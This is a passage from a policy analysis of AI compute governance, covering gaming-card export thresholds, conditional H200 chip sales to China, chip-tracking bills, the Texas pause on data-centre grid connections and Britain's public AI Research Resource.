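Aarne and Petrie admit that criminals could use a small number of gaming cards to run or adapt a model. They expect the danger to be limited because security measures would keep criminals from getting the weights of powerful models. That assumption fails when a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does. Even then, new restrictions on gaming cards would not help much, because people already own a vast number of unrestricted cards that no government could realistically recall.

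The claim about numbers is in some tension with IAPS's estimate that Chinese buyers could acquire millions of cards this decade. But Aarne and Petrie assume an international agreement with inspections. Without one, a country could stockpile cards openly.

### Will the line hold?

Gaming cards keep getting faster, while the limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022. The RTX 5080, Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card, has 15% more TPP than the RTX 4080 had 26 months earlier. Two more increases at that pace would bring Nvidia's second-fastest card to 4,800 around 2029. One increase is weak evidence of a trend, but ordinary gaming cards will eventually reach any fixed limit. BIS would then have to restrict a mass-market product or raise the limit. By then, better algorithms would have made a card at the old limit more useful for AI.

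One reply is that regulators could set the limit for gaming cards well above the current best one and review it every few years. At the growth rate between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card would take almost four years to reach a limit 50% above the RTX 5090. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect governments to monitor and renegotiate any technical threshold.

A margin of that size would allow China to buy gaming cards with nearly two-thirds of the TPP of an H100. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep China behind the frontier, because the gap between gaming and data-centre chips is widening. The H100 had three times the TPP of the RTX 4090, and the B200 has more than five times that of the RTX 5090. But if the aim is to keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach, each increase in the limit weakens the control a little more.

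A margin could also come from features that games hardly need. Most games run well with much less graphics memory than the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes, so a cap on memory would hurt AI users more than gamers. But IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops already fit gaming cards with larger memory chips. A limit on links between chips would be much harder to get around, because the chip in the RTX 4090 has no circuits for fast links.

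## Selling the H200 to China under conditions

The 2023 export limits in effect barred American companies from meeting Chinese demand for data-centre chips. In January 2026 the United States began allowing limited sales and charging for them. American companies can now apply for licences to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then kept out most of the chips, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

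### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed an earlier chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a data-centre chip could need a licence, and its performance density was low enough to avoid the other limits. Nvidia had reduced the arithmetic speed but kept fast memory, so the H20 was slow at training but good at inference. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

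On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the licensing part into force on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It now decides case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests:

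- TPP: 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832
- memory bandwidth: 4,800 gigabytes per second

The H200's total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth are each about three-quarters of the limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably set the TPP limit at 21,000 to make that chip eligible. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The H200 still has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted only nine months earlier.

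The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't use it to sell a new chip designed to fall just below the limits, as the H20 and the RTX 4090D were.

### What the seller has to certify

The rule's one numerical cap applies to each chip model separately. The TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP shipped to users in the United States since the model went on sale. Since every H200 has the same TPP, Nvidia can send China one H200 for every two it has shipped to American users. A chip sold only in China, like the H20, would have an allowance of zero. The cap doesn't count the newer chips that American customers buy, so the computing power exported to China would be much less than half of the total shipped to American users.

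The seller must also show that exports to China will not delay any American customer's existing or new orders for its advanced chips. It may not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These promises are hard to check when a company has a long backlog. The rule allows for "normal lead times", and an official would have to decide how much of a customer's wait was normal.

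Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The seller must confirm that they are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and must pass on the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips over the internet, the seller must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out computing may not, without BIS's agreement, transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing those weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does with its models.

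The seller must describe the physical security at the buyer's site. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory can detect chips that are faster than the licence allows, but it can't determine how the buyer will use the chips it tests.

The rule contains no payment clause. The charge comes from a separate proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which puts a 25% tariff on imported chips in two narrow performance ranges. One range, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic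 uses are exempt.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship it straight to China. But the easier licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. The chips therefore enter the United States, incur the tariff and leave again. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the usual refund of duty on goods that an importer re-exports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports instead.

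The table sorts the conditions by what they do to Chinese demand.

| Condition | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Report US shipments and the chip's specifications | Monitors |
| Do not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Directs chips to American buyers |
| Export no more than 50% of the TPP shipped to US users | Limits the quantity |
| Exclude military, intelligence and weapons users | Limits who may use the chips |
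| Check customers and list remote users | Monitors |
| Restrict transfers of model weights by cloud companies | Limits what users may do with the results |
| Describe physical security | Monitors |
| Have an American laboratory test each shipment | Monitors |
| Pay the 25% tariff | Limits demand by raising the price |

Most of the monitoring depends on information from the buyer. BIS promises to confirm the seller's statements routinely, but its officials can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's consent.

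### Beijing's limits on buying

China's government had doubts about the H200 from the start. By the time BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Six months later, on 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped under the licences and called the quantity "trivial". Quaggin (2026) adds in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that BIS had by then approved around ten buyers, including Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

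China also limited how many H200s its companies could buy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the US licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Ten companies could therefore have bought a million. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that total Chinese approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Chinese officials reportedly let companies use H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. This would reserve the foreign chips for the work where Chinese ones were weakest and keep a large market for domestic manufacturers.

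By November, several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about ten days, but would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. Measured by peak speed, those chips have nearly as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. At the same 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five days.

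The size of that stock is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this includes other chips of the H200's generation. Even if all of that had been spent on the stored H200s, they would have cost only $4,000 each, far too little. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. Most of the stock was probably unsold, sold in another quarter, or supplied by some other route.

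Chinese companies wanted more computing power than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. A 25% tariff would hardly deter buyers facing such prices. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful graphics card that meets the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them all, the revenue will be more than 14 times its licensed sales in the October quarter.

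Other demand had moved abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how imports of AI chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences to send advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, unless the user is American. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, so a Chinese shopping or video company can still rent chips abroad to recommend products or videos to its customers.

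On 17 November, a day after BIS released that rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The January rule still allowed case-by-case licences in early December. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's decision may therefore have had little immediate effect on Chinese companies' computing power.

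### The arguments over selling

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that a ban hands the market to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

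In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

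Huawei's growth shows that Chinese buyers have an alternative, but it is poor evidence that American controls created that alternative. During those six months, the United States was willing to license the H200 and China was keeping it out, so Huawei gained from Chinese restrictions as well as American ones. Sales also cannot create much dependence when Beijing limits them to avoid it. The supporters' strongest evidence is that Chinese companies were ready to pay three times the old price for a chip two generations behind Nvidia's latest.

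Critics see the same prices as proof that computing power is scarce in China and that every H200 relieves the shortage. CNA reports that Chinese chips can't yet match the H200, especially for training with Nvidia's software. At the end of 2025, China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, and releasing the Hong Kong stock could add almost a third to that. But few of these chips have arrived, so critics can't yet point to a Chinese model that the policy made possible.

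The disagreement depends largely on whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Chinese factories are already making all the AI chips they can, and buyers take every one, an imported H200 is almost pure gain for China. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, imports would take some of its customers and the money it needs for its next design. High prices suggest that the first case was closer in 2026. Beijing's reported instruction to keep using Chinese chips for inference would also lead imports to add to domestic supply rather than replace it.

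Sales of $2.4 billion were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, though a 25% tariff on the full amount would have raised $600 million for the government. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so Kress expected no effect on total revenue. If she is right, limiting Chinese demand changes who gets Nvidia's chips but hardly affects how many it sells, as long as the shortage lasts.

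### Bills on priority and tracking

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they went to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The January rule adopted part of the idea by requiring sellers to certify that exports would not delay American orders. However, BIS can change the rule without the vote in Congress that repealing the act would have required.

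Banks's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, goes further. As introduced in the House, it would make the Commerce Department tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block a licence with a joint resolution. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a House committee approved the bill by 42 to 2 in January. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale he wanted. The version negotiated for the 2026 defence bill would also bar exports to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so that ban would not by itself end the January policy.

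The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a forbidden country. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose this requirement. Either audits at the buyer's site or location checks through the chip itself would satisfy it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, when only random or very short-notice ones would keep an owner from moving smuggled chips before inspectors arrived.

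A location check can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner could delay a reply to make a chip seem further away. Making it seem closer would require a faster route for the signal or a faked reply.

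The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Nvidia software that can report where chips are. That makes it much harder to argue that tracking is impossible, though running software on a cooperative customer's servers is easier than building a check that a smuggler can't defeat.

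Both bills gained support in November after Huang left his post for 11 days, in a scandal involving a woman whose Singapore company was under investigation for export violations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the bills had backing from both parties and that the White House had helped draft parts of the package without endorsing it. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the two bills in the defence bill, together with a third, the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one, and Trump still had to sign it.

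If the Chip Security Act passes, officials should find it easier to notice when a chip licensed for Malaysia is moved to Shenzhen. But a Chinese customer could use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass every location check, so the government would still need cloud companies to report who their customers are.

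## The Texas pause on data-centre grid connections

Large data centres usually get their electricity from the public grid, through a connection that a utility and its regulators must approve. Governments can therefore limit computing without regulating chips or models. On 3 August 2026, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, halted approvals for new data centres until officials had audited the projects waiting for a connection. The halt was apparently still in force in early December, and the governor-elect had promised a broader one.

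### How much computing a gigawatt can run

According to the Epoch AI figures used earlier for OpenAI's data centres, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s. That gigawatt also powers the rest of each server, the network and the cooling.

Both results assume that the site uses all its power for AI and runs its chips at full load. Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills is 1.64 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 860,000 per gigawatt, which fits a mixture of the two chips.

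A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. In 2025 it projected that this would rise to about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. At a steady growth rate, that would be an increase of just under 15% a year, with use of about 476 terawatt-hours in 2025.

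The growth is concentrated in a few places. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN report that a quarter of planned US AI infrastructure is due to go to Texas.

### Why the queue overstates demand

Most of Texas has its own grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs it, and the state's Public Utility Commission supervises ERCOT. A developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power, and engineers simulate whether the grid could supply it at times of heavy demand. If it couldn't, the utility has to build new lines or substations first. ERCOT must also approve a large site before it starts drawing power.

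By August ERCOT had requests to connect about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90% of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The most the grid had ever supplied at once was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July. Running every data centre in the queue at full load all year would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what the International Energy Agency projects for all the world's data centres in 2030.

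Most of the data centres in the queue will never be built. Applying for power costs little compared with building a data centre, and an early place in the queue is valuable, so developers apply before they have a customer. They also apply at several sites for one project. A developer who wants one gigawatt and asks for it in five places adds five gigawatts to the queue. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

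The property company Cushman & Wakefield estimates that Texas has 3.4 gigawatts of data centres in operation, 4.7 under construction and nearly 29 planned. The total, about 37 gigawatts, is less than a tenth of what data centres have requested. The three estimates come from Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, which argues in favour of data centres.

ERCOT has tried to identify the serious projects. In June the Public Utility Commission approved a plan to study large requests in groups instead of one at a time. To enter the first group, Batch Zero, a developer had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt and supply technical models and plans. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 gigawatts in a second, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It excluded 373 totalling 302.2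 gigawatts. Together these come to 496.5 gigawatts, more than the 474 gigawatts reported in August, so the counts must differ in date or method.

Even the top tier would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the grid's record peak. If all that power went to GB200s, it could run about 80 million H100-equivalents, four times the total for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### The 2025 law on large users

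In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which covers any site that asks for more than 75 megawatts, whether it is a data centre or a factory. That much power can run about 52,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI law, in about eight weeks.

The developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request, show that it controls the land, and make a financial commitment towards new transmission lines. These sums are small for a company that intends to build. A gigawatt of AI hardware would cost about $23 billion at the Colossus supercomputer's hardware cost per megawatt. The Batch Zero security for a site of that size is $50 million, or about 0.2% of the hardware cost. That security is a much larger obstacle for a speculator with no customer.

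In September the Public Utility Commission softened the detailed rules by removing a proposed non-refundable fee and extending the deadlines for starting to use power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, separate from the security for Batch Zero. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that a customer can now fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. A developer could therefore hold on to power that another site was ready to use.

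The law also requires developers to tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that might lead them to change, delay or withdraw the first one. This should reveal many duplicates, but developers don't have to disclose requests for the same project in other states, such as Ohio or Virginia.

Large sites must also report backup generators that could supply at least half their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order these sites to run their generators or use less power. Most large sites connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply when it is already cutting off other customers. The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays large users to cut demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

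These powers would hardly slow AI development. If ERCOT shut down a data centre for 50 hours a year, the site would lose 0.6% of its computing time. A training run saves its progress regularly and can resume when the power returns. An interruption is worse for a company serving customers, but the company can send their requests to another site or run its generators.

### What Abbott paused

Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to finish the audit before any data-centre project moved forward. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) quotes his complaint that some data centres had failed to comply with an earlier state survey of water and electricity use. ERCOT stopped the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped granting approval to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

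The order covered every data centre in ERCOT's queue, whatever its size or purpose. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identified two likely exceptions: projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and projects that generate all their own power on site and don't connect to the ERCOT grid.

On 21 September Abbott made the second route harder by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, including the air permits they need for gas generators. That pause ended on 16 November, after ERCOT finished gathering information about effects on communities. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says the regulator had been told that the whole audit was complete, but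 ERCOT was still working on it in December. As of 28 November, National Law Review reported no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended.

The pause probably had little effect on the amount of computing available in 2026. ERCOT had planned to finish the Batch Zero study in April 2027 and allocate power for 2028 to 2032, so the delay mostly affects computing that would have come later. The pause immediately affected finished sites that were waiting for permission to switch on.

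### What the audit found out

ERCOT first planned to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By mid-September it had widened the audit to more than 400 (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT sent developers more than 250 questions. Abbott wanted to know who owned each project, how much electricity and water it would use, what tax breaks it received, and what it would do about noise.

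By 3 December, 95% of the projects had replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings a week later. The threat of losing a grid connection probably explains much of the high response rate, since Texas had struggled to get such information before.

The public will see far less. ERCOT asked developers to let it publish each project's energy use, water use, noise level and coordinates, but the developers of only six projects had indicated they would agree. ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the exact location. It planned a January release of the individual answers from developers who agreed.

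The answers could also help a government that wanted to monitor compute. Biden's revoked order covered the location and computing power of large clusters. The Texas audit collects ownership and peak electricity demand, but Abbott's list of required information did not mention chips or AI models. An official could roughly estimate the number of chips from a site's peak demand, but the result would vary by a factor of almost two depending on whether the site used H100s or GB200s, and it would be less accurate still if much of the site did ordinary cloud computing.

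### Moratoria, tariffs and federal orders

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised to stop all new data-centre approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) says the moratorium would cover environmental permits as well as grid connections, but that its length and legal reach are uncertain. Hinojosa doubts that she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. One bill before the legislature would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027. If she kept the moratorium in place until those rules took effect, it would last more than seven months.

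Pennsylvania's regulator has adopted a model tariff, a standard set of prices and contract terms, that would commit new customers of 50 megawatts or more to paying for longer. According to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026), a customer gets three to five years to build up its demand, followed by a contract of at least five years. It must pay minimum charges even if it uses less power or shuts down, and must pay for grid upgrades that would not be needed without it. The commitment lasts at least eight years, longer than the three to six years Epoch AI gives for a chip's life, so a developer has to expect enough business to justify replacing its first chips. The model is guidance, and the regulator will decide the details for each utility.

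The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. ERCOT was not among them because its grid lies within Texas and is largely outside FERC's authority. All six have filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals use similar tools, such as deposits and flexible service for customers willing to reduce their use on request. They differ on costs, on when operators can cut a customer's power, and on whether a project must bring its own supply.

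| Measure | Who it covers | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid pause | Data centres seeking an ERCOT connection | Delays new demand | No public sign that it had ended |
| Texas law of 2025 | Sites above 75 megawatts | Discourages speculative requests, allows emergency cuts | In force, with some rules unfinished |
| Hinojosa's moratorium | New data centres in Texas | Would delay grid connections and permits | Promised for January 2027 |
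| Pennsylvania model tariff | New users of 50 megawatts or more | Commits users to years of payments | Adopted as guidance |
| FERC orders | Large users in six grid regions | Will set costs and conditions for service | Proposals filed |

### Where the demand goes

Abbott's pause was meant to protect households from unreliable power and higher bills. If developers satisfy him on those points, Texas has no reason under this policy to refuse them. New data centres can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Life:Powered cites Alabama Power, which plans to cut rates by $160 million in 2027 and attributes this mainly to revenue from data centres. That is an average of $100 for each of its 1.6 million customers. Data centres lower bills only if they pay for the equipment they need and there is enough generation to supply them. Otherwise, the extra demand can raise electricity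 prices for everyone. A policy that protects households from higher bills may make data centres easier to build.

Developers can also avoid the grid. *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026), written by lawyers after Abbott's order, advises developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without an ERCOT connection. Kern finds that the projects going ahead have their own power, including a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. Since environmental permits resumed before grid approvals did, Texas has for now given developers a stronger reason to build gas generators. That protects the grid but may increase local pollution and noise.

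Other developers can move to another state or country. If Texas blocked all its planned AI data centres and half that capacity moved elsewhere in the United States, the country's planned total would fall by an eighth instead of a quarter. But moving takes time, because developers need new land, permits and power, and other regions are tightening their own rules. A long pause would also make existing grid connections more valuable, including those of former cryptocurrency miners.

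A grid pause is a poorly targeted tool for a government worried about dangerous AI. It treats a 100-megawatt site that trains a frontier model the same as one that stores photographs. A developer with enough connected capacity can keep training throughout the pause, while a smaller competitor may have to wait.

Computing power could also keep growing under a permanent limit on electricity as chips became more efficient. A data centre that replaces its H100s with GB200s can run about 75% more H100-equivalents on the same connection.

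## Britain's public AI computers

A government that buys AI chips itself can choose who uses them and for what, whereas a pause on grid connections treats every data centre alike. Since July 2025, Britain has given researchers and small companies free time on a group of public computers called the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The government wants to make the AIRR 20 times larger by 2030, but it would still have less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

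### The machines

AIRR began with two computers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The minister for AI told Parliament in April that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, the same numbers as at the launch (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Isambard-AI's chips have the same peak speed as an H100 and Dawn's are somewhat slower, so the total is at most about 6,472 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 270 times as many at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, Isambard-AI would need almost 18 months to perform 10^26 operations.

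The first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The government has since promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR. This is part of up to £2 billion for public computing, which will also pay for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

AIRR has so far expanded only in Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) from DSIT, then the science and technology department. The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips and is now open to users. Its builders did not disclose its full specification at the launch, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*. If Cambridge did get its sixfold increase, it has at most about 6,100 H100-equivalents,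 and AIRR as a whole has about 11,600. This total is 1.8 times the original capacity, so AIRR still has to grow about elevenfold in four years.

The government also states the goal as 420 exaflops, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second. This equals about 106,000 H100s if it is based on Nvidia's highest advertised speed for 8-bit numbers, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros. Much of that capacity may come from a national AI supercomputer planned for 2030. DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI* gives its budget as £750 million, or roughly $1 billion. If this machine had to supply all the remaining capacity, the budget would allow only about $11,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $35,000 per chip for the hardware in Colossus. Chips become cheaper for a given speed every year, so the goal is possible, but it depends on a large fall in price.

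### Who gets time and how

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the three main routes through which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, awards computing time. The table shows what the awards are worth at $2 per chip-hour and how long OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would take to supply the same number of chip-hours.

| Route | Who may apply | Chip-hours per project | Value | Time for OpenAI's fleet |
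|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 | $20,000 | 21 seconds |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | $40,000 | 41 seconds |
| AI Open Access | Universities, companies, public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | $100,000 to $2.8 million | 2 to 48 minutes |

The largest award is about half the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. A university could use it to train a serious scientific model, but not a frontier language model.

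The 2026 open-access round offered 8 million chip-hours in total, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The UK government's *AI open access call* gave priority to medical research, fusion energy, materials science, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Applicants had to show that their project was ambitious, that they had used GPUs before, and that they could not make progress without more computing.

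Applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Each was sent up to five from a different pool, so a harsh score could not improve the reviewer's own chances. Anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority for computing time, and a partial lottery could decide between proposals in the top or middle tier if there was not enough time for all of them. Using applicants as reviewers saves the cost of outside experts, and the lottery avoids the need for an exact ranking of near-equal proposals, which reviewers cannot provide.

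Companies have to share the cost because British law limits subsidies. For a small company's feasibility study, the computing may make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the company receives 50,000 chip-hours worth $100,000, the whole project must cost at least $143,000, and the company has to cover the other $43,000. For work closer to a finished product, the limit is 45%, so the company would have to cover $122,000 to receive the same chip-hours.

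The open-access rules reserve no time for AI safety research or public services. Public bodies can apply, and the government can interrupt other users' work for "urgent national requirements". In 2023 it also promised priority access to the team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. An earlier round offered 2 million chip-hours for work on the government's main aims, including the health service and clean energy, according to UKRI. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* lists AI safety among the computer's uses, but that does not show how much time safety projects received.

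### What users have done with it

The government's own evidence (DSIT, 2025) describes RETFound, a model that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained to detect disease from images of the retina. They used 8 to 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips for a month. Because computing power was short, they reduced the images from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, which discards about 98% of the pixels. If the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of pixels, training on the full images would take roughly 110,000 to 225,000 H100 chip-hours. That would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at market prices and is well within the range of an open-access award.

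Many researchers seem to have been in this position. DSIT reported that UKRI's earlier AI cluster was oversubscribed by 350%. Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Isambard-AI's director called the demand "pent up". In an official evaluation, the consultancy London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient at first but that demand was starting to reach it, partly because the government's Sovereign AI fund now also gives computing time to start-ups.

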